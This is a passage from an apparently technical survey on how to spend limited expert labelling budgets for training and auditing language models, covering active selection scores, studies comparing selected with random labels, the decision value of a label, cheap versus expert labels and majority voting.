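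Missing rewards can break a common exploration method, in which an agent assumes that anything untried is excellent until experience shows otherwise. *Beyond Optimism* (Parisi, Kazemipour and Bowling, 2024) describes a corridor with a small coin at the near end and a large one at the far end. The agent can see what the coins are worth only after pressing a button, which carries a penalty. An optimistic agent never presses it, because it knows about the penalty and already expects both coins to be excellent. It takes the nearer coin, sees no reward, and so never learns that the coin is worth less than it expected.

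Their solution is to separate exploration from expected reward. The agent occasionally seeks out the action it has tried least, even if that action looks bad, and does so less often as it gains experience. They prove that the agent eventually learns the best policy, provided that it can reach every situation and observe each reward in at least one of them. Their proof for small environments doesn't carry over directly to language models, which rarely produce the same long answer twice, so counting how often each answer has been tried isn't a reliable guide.

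The earlier convergence result for monitored processes that Parisi and colleagues cite also assumes that the monitor shows either the true reward or nothing, but real experts sometimes give the wrong reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls the problem hopeless if the agent can never see any rewards, since no exploration strategy can then reveal which actions are good.

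## Choosing which outputs an expert should label

In active learning, a developer chooses the examples to label by predicting which labels will help most. The developer trains a model on a few labels, uses it to score the unlabelled candidates, sends the highest-scoring ones to the expert, retrains the model on the answers and repeats. Christiano and colleagues did this when they requested labels for the comparisons on which their reward models disagreed. A developer can instead pick candidates at random, which takes no computation and is surprisingly hard to beat.

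### Scores for choosing outputs

Suppose a reward model predicts that an expert will prefer answer A to answer B with probability p. The simplest score is the entropy of that prediction,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which measures in bits how unsure the model is about the label. It is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 bits at 90% and 0.08 bits at 99%. Choosing by entropy, or uncertainty sampling, therefore means asking about the predictions closest to 50%.

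A model can predict a 50% chance that an expert will prefer one answer either because it hasn't learned enough to tell or because experts are evenly split. The prediction's entropy is the same in both cases. Labels can reduce the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but no number of labels will remove the second, called aleatoric.

An ensemble, a group of models trained slightly differently on the same task, can help to separate the two. If the models' predictions are p₁, p₂ and so on, with an average of p̄, two common scores are

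disagreement = average of (pₖ − p̄)²

expected information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(pₖ).

Suppose an ensemble has two models. For a pair of jokes, both predict a 50% chance that the expert will prefer the first. For a pair of proofs, one model predicts 90% and the other 10%. The average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so the entropy is 1 bit for both. But the disagreement is 0 for the jokes and 0.16 for the proofs, and the expected information gain is 0 bits and 0.53 bits respectively. The expert should compare the proofs, because the answer will show which model is closer to the truth.

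If a developer simply takes the ten highest-scoring candidates, they may be near copies of each other, and the expert will answer almost the same question ten times. Diversity scores avoid this by rating a whole set of candidates together. A reward model represents each answer as a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer weights them to produce a score. Let x be the difference between two answers' features. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, recommend choosing the set of comparisons that maximises

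det( Σ p(1 − p) x xᵀ ),

where det is the determinant of a matrix and the sum covers every comparison in the set. This rule, called D-optimality, comes from the statistics of experimental design.

For example, suppose the only features are length and politeness, the developer can get two labels, and p is 50% for every comparison. If both comparisons differ by one unit and only in length, the determinant is 0, because the developer would learn nothing about the value of politeness from the labels. If one comparison differs by one unit only in length and the other by one unit only in politeness, the determinant is 0.0625.

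The factor p(1 − p) gives little weight to comparisons with an obvious winner. It is 0.25 when p is 50% but about 0.01 when p is 99%. Shen and colleagues point out that a chess game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player. They tested eight scores on two datasets, with language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and methods of this type performed best and most consistently.

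*Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) uses D-optimality to choose both the conversation and the person who judges it. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) lists other families of scores, such as those that estimate how much a label would change the model or reduce its expected error.

### Tests against random selection

Christiano and colleagues tested their disagreement score on simulated robots and Atari games, using computer-generated comparisons. On some tasks, choosing queries by the score did worse than choosing them at random. They describe the score as a crude approximation and say that ideally they would choose queries by the expected value of the information each would provide.

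Five years later, language models seemed to offer a better opportunity, because their labels took longer to collect. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, estimate that the 100,000 comparisons used to train a summarisation model would take over four years of full-time work at five minutes each. They used existing human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. At each step, their method drew 16 comparisons at random and used a score to choose one to label, up to 4,096 labels. They tried uncertainty sampling, ensemble disagreement and a method that relies on one randomly chosen member of the ensemble at a time. None produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random selection.

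Gleave and Irving tested whether an ensemble of reward models disagreed most where it was most wrong. They replaced the human labels with those of a model trained on the full dataset, so they knew the true probability of every label. Even with 42 models, the correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, which means disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. They suspect the models were too similar because all of them started from the same pre-trained language model. Pre-training reduces the number of labels a reward model needs, but it may also make an ensemble's disagreements less informative.

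Their test may also have left little room for improvement. Even after training on all 92,858 available comparisons, a reward model of the same size agreed with people only 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results in a different setting. For each prompt, a small Google model wrote 100 answers, and an algorithm picked two for a simulated rater to compare. The most successful method, double Thompson sampling, draws one reward model at random from an ensemble and picks the answer that model scores highest. It then keeps drawing until a reward model gives its highest score to a different answer. The rater therefore sees two answers that each have some chance of being the best. This method needed about a tenth as many comparisons to match the quality that random pairs reached after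 30,000.

Choosing the pair with the most disagreement worked very well at first but later fell far behind. Dwaracherla and colleagues suggest that it kept collecting information whether or not the information helped to find good answers. An ensemble can disagree strongly about how bad two poor answers are, and settling that question doesn't help to find good ones. This may also help explain the contrast with Gleave and Irving, who measured the reward model's accuracy on a whole test set rather than its ability to pick the best of a hundred answers, which doesn't require accurate scores for the worst ones.

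In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained the language model as well as the reward model. For each prompt, their 9-billion-parameter model wrote 16 answers, and the simulated rater compared the pair that an ensemble of 100 small networks disagreed about most. One prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would have been useless, so the algorithm selected "positive" and "Neutral" instead. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method matched standard training with 200,000.

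Selection accounted for only part of that tenfold saving. The standard method collected all its labels on the original model's answers, while the new one updated both models after every 64 labels. Frequent updates did much better than the standard method even when the pairs were chosen at random. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving once their method has a million labels, but this projection extends the standard method's curve from 200,000 labels to a billion. Their algorithm chose only which answers to compare, and went through all the prompts in random order.

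*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found no consistent advantage over random selection when a selection method chose the prompts and answers to label. The measure was how often judges preferred the trained model in tests of helpfulness, harmlessness and instruction following. The study trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with direct preference optimization, which uses comparisons between answers without a separate reward model. The selection method chose the prompts on which the model's answers varied most, then the pairs of answers with the largest difference in estimated reward. Reward models and judges from the GPT-5 family supplied the labels.

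Selecting which pairs to label sometimes made training safer. When one 2-billion-parameter model was trained to be harmless on random pairs, some runs collapsed, and its average score on general ability tests fell by 10 to 12 points. With selected pairs, the average barely changed. The differences were much smaller for stronger models.

Selection also made each cycle of labelling and training take about 20 times as long. That is a serious drawback when a model judge supplies the labels, but the extra computing might cost little compared with a $200 expert review. More important for expert oversight, the models learned no more from the selected labels than from random ones. However, Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method, which prefers large reward differences and so favours comparisons with an obvious winner. D-optimality would give those comparisons very little weight.

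### Why the gains are often small

When the rater is simulated, active selection often needs far fewer comparisons than random selection. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), random selection needed 958 comparisons to predict a simulated person's preferences with 10% error. Selection by expected information gain needed 563, and a method called boundary lookahead needed 413. One test in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used crowd-sourced human comparisons. No active method in that test beat its own random version, though none of the reward models became very accurate. Gleave and Irving also used real people's choices and found no benefit from active selection.

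Simulated raters may make selection look better than it is. In both Google studies, a larger model scored the answers, and the simulated raters chose between them using the same formula that reward models assume. An unexpected choice therefore came either from random noise, which the formula already includes, or from an error in the reward model's scores. People also make unexpected choices because they get tired, misread questions or apply different standards, and selection methods can wrongly treat these choices as something worth learning. The problem is greatest for close or confusing comparisons, which many selection scores favour.

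Random selection is also a stronger method than it seems. A pre-trained language model already knows a great deal, so it may need only a general indication of what people want, and a random sample of its own answers provides varied examples. Oh and colleagues think this is why selection made so little difference in their experiments. If all the candidates are about equally informative, choosing them by a score can't work much better than choosing them at random.

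A more accurate reward model may not lead to a better language model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) proves limits on how many labels its method needs to learn a reward model, but leaves open how the reward model's performance affects the language model trained with it. The success of double Thompson sampling suggests that selection works best when the score accounts for how the developer will use the labels.

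### What selected labels leave out

Labels on selected outputs also misrepresent the outputs as a whole. In the running example, someone who looked only at the labels on flagged outputs would conclude that a quarter of all outputs are defective, and a model trained on those labels without correcting for the selection could learn to report defects too often.

The scores also depend on the model's current predictions, which is a harder problem to fix. If a model confidently predicts that a certain type of output is sound, entropy gives those outputs a low score and the expert never sees them. If the prediction is wrong, it stays wrong because no label corrects it. An ensemble has the same weakness if all its members make the same mistake, which is more likely when they share a pre-trained model.

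Developers can protect themselves by setting aside part of the labeling budget for randomly chosen outputs. In the running example, labeling 200 random outputs would estimate the 2% error rate with a standard error of about one percentage point, and would give every type of output some chance of review. The other 800 labels could go to the outputs with the highest scores. Alternatively, the developer can use the weighted random selection that Kossen and colleagues recommend.

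### What a label is worth to a decision

If the purpose of a label is to decide what to do with an output, the developer can calculate its value directly. Suppose shipping a defective output costs 50 units and rejecting a sound one costs 10. If q is the chance that an output is defective, shipping it without review costs 50q on average, and rejecting it costs 10(1 − q). Without a label, the developer takes the cheaper option. A perfect label removes the remaining expected loss, so its value is

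the smaller of 50q and 10(1 − q).

This value is highest at q = 1/6, where the two costs are equal. The table compares the value with the entropy of the same prediction.

| Chance of a defect | Cheaper option without a label | Value of a perfect label | Entropy (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | Ship | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 10% | Ship | 5.0 | 0.47 |
| 16.7% | Either | 8.3 | 0.65 |
| 50% | Reject | 5.0 | 1.00 |
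| 80% | Reject | 2.0 | 0.72 |

Suppose the developer loses 50 units by shipping a defect and 10 by rejecting a sound output. Uncertainty sampling would first send the expert an output with a 50% chance of a defect, but a label there is worth only as much as one on an output with a 10% chance. Without a label, the developer would reject the first output and ship the second, losing 5 units on average in each case. A label is worth most when the chance of a defect is one in six, because shipping and rejecting then both lose 8.3 units on average. It would be worth most at 50% only if the two mistakes were equally bad. If shipping a defect lost 990 units and rejecting a sound output still lost 10, a label would be worth most at 1%.

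In the running example, about 25% of the outputs that the model judge flags are defective, as are about 0.4% of those it passes. Given the costs in the table, a developer with no expert available should reject the flagged outputs and ship the rest. A perfect label is then worth 7.5 units on a flagged output and 0.2 on an unflagged one. A thousand labels on flagged outputs would save about 7,500 units, compared with about 690 if the developer spread them at random over all outputs. The savings on flagged outputs come entirely from recovering sound ones, because the developer would have rejected the defective ones anyway.

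Expert mistakes can make a label worthless. Suppose an expert misses 10% of defects and reports a defect in 10% of sound outputs. When q is 1/6, that expert's label is still worth 6.7 units instead of 8.3. But when q is 2%, a report of a defect raises the chance that the output is defective to only 15.5%. This is below one in six, so the developer should ship the output whatever the expert reports. Review is then useful only if the expert can be more careful or a second expert can confirm the finding.

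The formula leaves out the information a label gives about other outputs. Suppose 500 outputs use the same piece of code, which has a 2% chance of containing a bug that would make all of them defective. A label on one of them is worth only 1 unit for that output, but 500 units for the group. The expert should therefore label one of them before an isolated output with q at 1/6, where a label is worth 8.3 units. When training a model, the benefit to other outputs is usually the main reason to get a label, but it is much harder to calculate.

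### Labelling as a bandit problem

In practice, outputs keep arriving, and each label affects which output to label next. Researchers often model this as a bandit problem, a repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs, like the one Krueger and colleagues analysed. *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs* (2024) describes preference training this way, with possible answers to a prompt as the options and a person's preference between two answers as the feedback.

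*Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (Wei, Pal and colleagues, 2026) studies a version with a fixed budget. In each of T rounds, a prompt arrives and an algorithm sends it to one of K language models. The algorithm can have only m answers evaluated in total, where m is much smaller than T. It can choose these from any round so far.

Their algorithm asks for feedback at regular intervals. Each time, it looks back over past prompts and chooses the one that most increases the determinant of a matrix built from the features of the prompts evaluated so far, much as in D-optimality. If each prompt has d features, the regret, which here leaves out the cost of feedback, grows no faster than

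d × T × √(K/m),

ignoring logarithmic factors. If each request reveals how well all K models would have answered, the factor of √K disappears. In that case, Wei and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do better than T × √(d/m) in the worst case, apart from a constant factor. Both formulas imply that halving the regret takes four times as much feedback, just as halving a standard error takes four times as many random labels.

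They tested the algorithm with six language models and 60,000 prompts from an existing dataset in which GPT-4 had judged the answers. The table shows the regret when each request reveals the quality of only one answer. The baseline evaluates the latest answer instead of going back to an earlier one.

| Evaluations (m) | Looking back | Latest answer only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 3,583 | 3,790 |
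| 5,000 | 2,296 | 3,021 |
| 10,000 | 1,839 | 2,538 |
| 20,000 | 1,568 | 2,091 |

Looking back reduced regret by only 5% with 1,000 evaluations, but by about a quarter with 5,000 or more. It did better with 5,000 evaluations than the baseline did with 10,000, so choosing what to evaluate at least halved the labels needed. When each request revealed the quality of all six answers, choosing what to evaluate made almost no difference, and the baseline did slightly better with 1,000 requests.

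Evaluating all six answers to a prompt, however, was very effective. After 1,000 such requests, or 6,000 judgments, regret was 673, compared with 1,839 after 10,000 single judgments. An expert who has already spent an hour understanding a task may be able to judge several answers to it fairly quickly, which would save even more of the expert's time.

*Budget-Optimal Task Allocation for Reliable Crowdsourcing Systems* (Karger, Oh and Shah, 2014) studies how many answers to collect for each yes-or-no question when workers may be wrong. If a worker is right with probability a, the number of answers needed per question for a given error rate is inversely proportional to the average of (2a − 1)² across workers. Workers who are right 60% of the time must therefore give about six times as many answers as workers who are right 75% of the time. Choosing each new question in light of earlier answers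 doesn't change how fast the number of answers grows as the developer demands greater reliability. But the proof assumes that all questions are equally hard and that each worker appears only once. A developer who can identify the best experts and go back to them may gain more from choosing questions this way.

In *Optimistic Knowledge Gradient Policy for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowdsourcing* (2013), Chen, Lin and Zhou try to find the majority view on each of a set of questions on which people disagree to different degrees. Under a natural policy, the knowledge gradient, the developer buys the label that is expected to improve accuracy most. Suppose the developer starts by treating every possible share of people who would say yes as equally likely. A guess about the majority view is then right 50% of the time, rising to 75% after one yes. A second yes, which has a two-thirds chance,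 would raise this to 87.5%, while a no would bring it back to 50%. Expected accuracy after the second label is still 75%, so that label appears worthless.

The knowledge gradient can therefore get stuck after one label per question, even though several more labels together would be very useful. To fix this, Chen, Lin and Zhou score each question by the better of its two possible outcomes. A second label then scores 12.5 percentage points, so the policy keeps requesting labels. With a large enough budget, it finds the majority view on every question.

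### When to stop

A developer who wants to decide what to do with individual outputs can stop buying labels when the most valuable remaining label is worth less than it costs. Suppose a unit is $100. Shipping a defect then costs $5,000, rejecting a sound output costs $1,000, and a $200 expert review costs 2 units. Under the formula for a perfect label, a review is worth its cost if the chance of a defect is between 4% and 80%. In the running example, all 6,500 flagged outputs would be worth reviewing, and none of the others would. The budget covers only 1,000 labels, which is a good argument for a larger budget.

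This rule works only if the labels can be valued separately. If several labels are needed to change a decision, each one can look worthless on its own, as in the crowdsourcing example. Krueger and colleagues faced the same problem with rewards that were costly to observe, so they compared the cost of a whole series of queries with the loss from stopping.

Deciding when to stop buying training labels is harder. A developer can test the model on randomly chosen labelled examples after each batch and stop when accuracy no longer improves, but small improvements are difficult to detect. With 200 test labels and an accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 3.2 percentage points, so a batch that raises accuracy by one point could easily appear not to help.

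The result by Wei and colleagues suggests how the budget should grow with the number of outputs. Suppose, ignoring constants, that regret is T/√m and each label costs c. The total, T/√m + cm, is smallest when

m = (T/2c)^(2/3).

A thousand times as many outputs would then justify only a hundred times as many labels, so the best audit rate falls as the system produces more. Total cost grows as the two-thirds power of the number of outputs, the same rate Krueger and colleagues found for worst-case regret when every observation has a cost. The calculation assumes that old labels remain useful, so a developer who keeps changing the model will need new labels more often.

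## Dividing a fixed budget among cheap, expert and repeated labels

A developer with a fixed budget has to decide which outputs to label and what kind of labels to buy. For the price of one expert label, the developer might get ten cheap ones, or thousands, or a second opinion on an output that another expert has already judged. The best division depends on how accurate the cheap labels are, how capable the model already is and what each output costs to produce.

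### Three regimes

*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) is an early study of the trade-off between cheap and expert labels. Mallen and Belrose turned standard language tests into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given answer to a science question is correct. The tests' own answers served as expert labels, at a hypothetical price of $1 each. Cheap labels were priced at ten cents and came from a language model with half a billion parameters, fine-tuned on each test. They used these labels to train Llama-3 8B, which has 16 times as many parameters.

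The basic method, sequential fine-tuning, trains the model on cheap labels until its performance on a held-out set stops improving, and then on expert labels for different questions. The held-out labels count towards the budget. The table shows the best accuracy at each budget, averaged over three tests on which guessing would score 50%.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Share of labels that were cheap |
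| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

With $64 or less, which Mallen and Belrose call the quantity-dominant regime, it was best to buy only cheap labels. The budget is too small to train the model fully even on cheap labels, but these are right often enough to improve it. Between about $256 and $512, in the mixed regime, the budget buys enough cheap labels to get nearly all the improvement they can provide, and the remaining money is better spent on expert labels. From $1,024, in the quality-dominant regime, there is enough money to train the model fully on expert labels, and cheap ones add almost nothing.

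The share of labels that are cheap is a poor guide to the share of money spent on them. A developer who spent all of the $257 in those proportions would get about 1,200 cheap labels and 135 expert ones, and would spend about half the money on each kind. At $1,025, cheap labels would make up 30% of the labels but only 4% of the spending.

The boundaries between regimes depend on the price and quality of the cheap labels. At 50 cents per label, sequential fine-tuning with a $257 budget reached only 63% accuracy. At one cent, reaching 70% took $17, compared with $65 at ten cents. When a larger model supplied better cheap labels, the mixed regime became less pronounced because they worked well on their own.

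Mallen and Belrose also used uncertainty sampling to choose the questions for expert labels, after the model had learned from cheap ones. With a budget of $257, this raised accuracy from 77% to 79%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. It made no difference at the other budgets in the table. The method also requires pausing training while the experts work, which could take weeks if each label takes hours.

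Larger models needed fewer expert labels. On MMLU, a broad test of exam questions, 256 or even 1,024 expert labels did not reliably draw out the knowledge in Llama-3 8B, but they drew out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted. The mixed regime may therefore still exist for larger models, but at much smaller budgets.

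These results probably understate the cost of cheap labels. The small model that supplied them had learned from 8,000 correct answers, which would have cost $8,000 at the study's prices, more than any budget in the table. A developer avoids this cost only if they already have a good model judge. The tests also cover material that the larger models had mostly learned already, so those models could pick up the task from a few labels. Teaching a model something new will probably take many more. Mallen and Belrose did not study accuracies above 99%, where expert labels might matter more for settling difficult cases, or less if the model already understands the task well.

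### Getting more from cheap labels

Later work on images shows a similar pattern with labels that take real human time. In *Do Instance Priors Help Weakly Supervised Semantic Segmentation?* (2026), a detailed outline of the objects in one image takes an hour and a half, while a rough scribble takes about two minutes. A budget of 109 hours is enough for about 73 detailed labels or 3,000 scribbles. At that budget, the scribbles gave results 18.5% better than the detailed labels did, and similar to those from 4,463 hours of detailed labelling. This is partly because a pre-trained model expands each scribble into an outline.

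Other researchers try to use only the cheap labels that are likely to be right. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) gives each label from a weaker model a trust score and discards those with low scores. Stronger models trained on the remaining labels matched and sometimes beat models trained on correct answers in tests of world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the stronger model can already answer. The stronger model then learns from its own answers to those questions and from the weaker model's labels on the rest. If such filters work on harder tasks, developers could keep using cheap labels at larger budgets, but a filter can't supply a correct label where every cheap one is wrong.

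### A study in which mixing did not help

Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues compared the two kinds of label at more realistic prices in *Human or Synthetic?* (2026). They trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to give helpful answers and to summarise Reddit posts. The human data came from existing sets of comparisons between two answers, at an estimated $1.30 per comparison. For the synthetic data, an 8-billion-parameter model wrote both the prompts and the answers, and a larger model judged which answer was better. Each synthetic comparison cost about one cent for helpfulness and two cents for summaries.

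Each model first learned to imitate the preferred answers, then trained on the comparisons with direct preference optimization. Budgets ran from $100 to $1,000 for both sources, plus $13,000 for human data, enough for 10,000 comparisons. Models were scored by win rate, the share of test prompts on which a model judge preferred the trained model's answer to a reference answer.

Synthetic data improved helpfulness mostly within the first few hundred dollars of spending. Adding more had little benefit or did some harm, and one model's win rate fell from 88% to 79% when the budget reached $1,000. Human data had little effect up to $1,000, which buys only 769 comparisons, but at $13,000 it beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

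On summaries, human data never matched synthetic data. Llama-3.1-8B reached a win rate of 72% with synthetic data but only 59% with $13,000 of human data. Qwen-2.5-7B, which could already summarise fairly well, got worse when trained on small amounts of human data. Its win rate fell from 41% without training to 20% after 230 comparisons, and took about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

Banerjee and colleagues then split $13,000 between the sources, spending 95% to 99% of it on human data. Because synthetic comparisons are cheap, even the 99% split for helpfulness contained about 9,900 human comparisons and 12,700 synthetic ones. The mixtures almost always did worse than the better source alone, and sometimes worse than either source alone. For Llama-3.1-8B's summaries, every mixture scored between 52% and 56%. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that developers are better off choosing one source.

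### Why the two studies may disagree

One likely reason is the order of training. Mallen and Belrose used expert labels last, so the model could unlearn some of the mistakes it had picked up from cheap ones. Banerjee and colleagues mixed the sources in the same run, so the two kinds of example competed throughout. *Good Enough?* (2025), a large study of medical images, found that label quality was essential for models put straight into use but mattered little in a first stage of training followed by fine-tuning. This supports using expert labels last, although neither budget study tried both approaches on the same data.

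Banerjee and colleagues may also have tested mixtures at the wrong budget. In the mixed regime, a developer can afford all the useful cheap labels but too few expert ones. For helpfulness, this happens at about $1,000, where synthetic data had stopped helping and human data had barely started to. But they tested mixtures only at $13,000, where human data alone already worked well for two of the models.

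The more expensive labels also differed in quality between the two studies. Mallen and Belrose's expert labels were correct answers, whereas Banerjee and colleagues used people's preferences, some of them very unreliable. One of their sources inferred preferences from the scores of Reddit comments, and models trained on it became less helpful than they were before training. Paying $1.30 gets a crowdworker's quick opinion. If an expert review costs $200, $13,000 would buy only 65 labels, and we can't tell from the study how useful they would be.

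Finally, Banerjee and colleagues measured success with a model judge, and for summaries its instructions closely resembled those for the judge that labelled the synthetic data. Both sets of instructions stressed coverage, accuracy and coherence and played down the poster's tone. This would favour synthetic data if people care about other qualities. As a check, two of the researchers judged 50 pairs of summaries themselves. The model judge agreed with one 78% of the time and with the other 66%, while the two researchers agreed with each other 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each figure has a standard error of six or seven percentage points, so the check can't rule out a moderate bias.

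For tasks with a correct answer, Mallen and Belrose's experiment is probably the better guide, so a developer with many cheap labels and a few good expert ones should train on the expert ones last. For tasks that depend on taste, it makes sense to test a small batch of human labels before buying thousands.

### What a majority vote is worth

A developer can also improve labels by asking several people about the same output. If each of three people is right with probability q and they make mistakes independently, the majority is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

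q³ + 3q²(1 − q).

If three people are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time (51.2% when all three are right plus 38.4% when exactly two are). With five such people, it is right 94.2% of the time. Voting helps less when individuals are close to guessing. Three people who are each right 60% of the time reach only 64.8%.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008) point out in *Get Another Label?* that a majority vote can also be less accurate than the best labeller in it. If three labellers are right 65%, 80% and 95% of the time, the majority is right about 91% of the time. The developer would do better to ask only the third labeller, so letting two novices outvote an expert is a poor use of the expert's time.

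Even when voting improves each label, the same money could have paid for labels on more outputs. To compare the two, write a label as +1 for a sound output and −1 for a defective one. If labels are wrong with probability e, the average label for an output is its true value multiplied by

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e.

Errors therefore weaken every pattern in the labels by this factor, while a single label stays about as noisy as before. A pattern half as strong takes four times as many labels to detect, just as halving a standard error does, so n labels are worth about

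n(1 − 2e)²

clean ones. This is the same factor that determined how many answers crowdworkers had to give in the study by Karger, Oh and Shah.

Suppose the budget covers 3,000 labels from people who are right 80% of the time. One label on each of 3,000 outputs is worth 3,000 × 0.6² = 1,080 clean labels. Taking the majority of three labels on each of 1,000 outputs reduces the error rate to 10.4%, but is worth only 1,000 × 0.792² = 627 clean labels. The formula is approximate and works best for faint patterns, such as a small difference between two models. It can undervalue clean labels when a model could learn a simple rule perfectly from a few of them.

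A developer can estimate the factor from how often labelers agree, without knowing any correct answers. If two equally accurate people make independent errors and agree with probability A, then (1 − 2e)² equals 2A − 1. Experts on GDPval agreed 71% of the time, so each of their labels would be worth about 0.42 clean ones. The actual value could be higher because some of the disagreement was about taste, or lower because people can make the same mistake.

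Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove a stronger result: with a large enough budget, collecting one label per question gives the best chance of identifying which of two models is more accurate on yes-or-no questions. They also checked nearly five billion combinations of accuracies and sample sizes and found no exception, even with small budgets.

Taking the majority of three labels per question multiplies the measured difference between the models by 1 + 2q(1 − q), which is at most 1.5. Using the same number of labels on three times as many questions, with one label each, reduces the relative noise by a factor of √3, or about 1.73, so it always helps more.

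Single labels can rank models correctly but give the wrong accuracy for each. If labels are right 80% of the time, a model that is right 90% of the time will match the labels only 74% of the time. Dorner and Hardt therefore make an exception for developers who need a precise accuracy figure. They make another for cases where label errors favour the worse model, which can happen if that model has learned the labellers' mistakes.

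### When producing an output is expensive

The argument for single labels assumes that new outputs are free. If producing an output costs as much as c labels, labelling it once costs c + 1 and labelling it three times costs c + 3. For people who are right 80% of the time, three labels are better when

0.627/(c + 3) > 0.36/(c + 1),

which means c has to be greater than about 1.7. The table shows how many clean labels a budget of 3,000 label prices is worth.

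| Cost of an output, in labels | One label each | Three labels each | Five labels each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,080 | 627 | 469 |
| 1 | 540 | 470 | 391 |
| 2 | 360 | 376 | 335 |
| 5 | 180 | 235 | 235 |
| 10 | 98 | 145 | 156 |

A language model can draft an answer for a few cents, so most training outputs belong in the first row. But if each new test question also needs a reference answer written by an expert, three reviews per question would be better than one. GDPval reports 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review one, so producing each question takes at least as much expert time as 3.7 reviews.

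Experiments by Sheng and colleagues, who trained decision trees on 12 datasets with simulated labellers, mostly fit this calculation. When labellers were right 60% of the time and an item cost as much as three labels, labelling each item five times beat labelling it once on 11 datasets and tied on the other. Keeping all five answers with suitable weights worked at least as well as taking the majority, but had no advantage when labellers were right 80% of the time.

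However, Sheng and colleagues sometimes found repeated labels better even when items were free. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 items and labellers who were right 60% of the time, additional labels on the same items helped more than new items. With 50 items and labellers who were right 80% of the time, new items helped more. The simple formula would favour new items in both cases, but it assumes the learner averages out errors well, and a decision tree may not. Dorner and Hardt note that a later study of fine-tuned language models with realistic label errors favoured single labels.

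*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) also favours one label per item if new items are free and workers are accurate enough. It proves this for a method that estimates each worker's reliability from how often their labels differ from the model's predictions during training. Its experiments on images, some with real crowdworkers, support the result. *REALM* (2026) applies a similar way of estimating reliability to fine-tuning language models.

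Repeated judging made the synthetic data in *Human or Synthetic?* expensive. The judge compared each pair of answers 32 times, which cost $1,053 for the helpfulness data, while writing all the conversations cost $16. Its votes matched the majority 92% of the time, so most of the repetition changed nothing. One vote per pair would have made the data about 22 times cheaper. More votes also can't correct a consistent bias in the judge, such as favoring long answers.

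### Where to spend a second opinion

Instead of labelling every output once or three times, a developer can get two labels for each and ask for a third only if they disagree. With labellers who are right 80% of the time, this gives the same 89.6% accuracy as three labels but uses an average of 2.32 labels per output. Repeated labelling then beats single labels once an output costs more than about 0.8 times as much as a label. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) generalises this by labelling each image until its answer is certain enough. In simulations, this covered 23% to 50% more images for the same money.

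Sheng and colleagues tried requesting more labels for the items whose existing labels were most evenly mixed, but this spent most of the budget on a few items. If labellers are right 60% of the time, an item with 600 positive and 400 negative labels is almost certainly positive, but its labels are still mixed enough for this rule to keep requesting more. An item with three positive labels and no negative ones would get low priority because its labels all agree, yet it has a 23% chance of being negative if positive and negative items are equally common. Sheng and colleagues got better results by combining the estimated chance that the current majority was wrong with the model's uncertainty. This raised average accuracy to 79%, compared with 74% when every item got the same number of labels.

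When defects are rare, a second opinion is most useful on outputs that a first expert has reported as defective. Suppose an expert checks 1,000 random outputs from the running example, missing 10% of defects and wrongly reporting 10% of sound outputs. The expert will report 18 of the 20 defects and 98 sound outputs. If a second, equally accurate expert checks only those 116 reports, about 16 defects and 10 false alarms will remain. The share of reports that are correct rises from 16% to 62% with 116 extra labels, instead of the 1,000 needed to check everything twice. This works only if the experts don't make the same mistakes.

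### When disagreement is information

All these calculations treat disagreement as error, but people sometimes disagree because the instructions are ambiguous, the case is borderline or their standards differ. Sheng and colleagues quote a survey of five experts in which no two agreed on more than 65% of diagnoses. According to the survey, this may be because the experts had gained their experience in different places. If so, a majority vote would depend on where the experts had worked.

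Voting also hides how many people disagree, which matters if the model is going to serve the minority too. Suppose 60% of lawyers prefer contract A to contract B. With enough votes, A will win almost every time, and a reward model trained only on the results will learn that A is clearly better. A reward model trained on the individual choices would score A just 0.4 points higher, which correctly predicts that 40% of lawyers would choose B.

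A developer can check whether experts disagree because of errors or because they hold different standards by asking them to judge some outputs again after they have forgotten their first answers. Experts who contradict themselves are making errors, and more labels will help. If they repeat their own answers but differ from one another, the developer has to either decide whose standard to use or keep the differences in the data. Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels for each output in a small sample for this purpose, then improving the instructions and choosing suitable labellers before moving to single labels at scale.

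## Combining many noisy sources of labels

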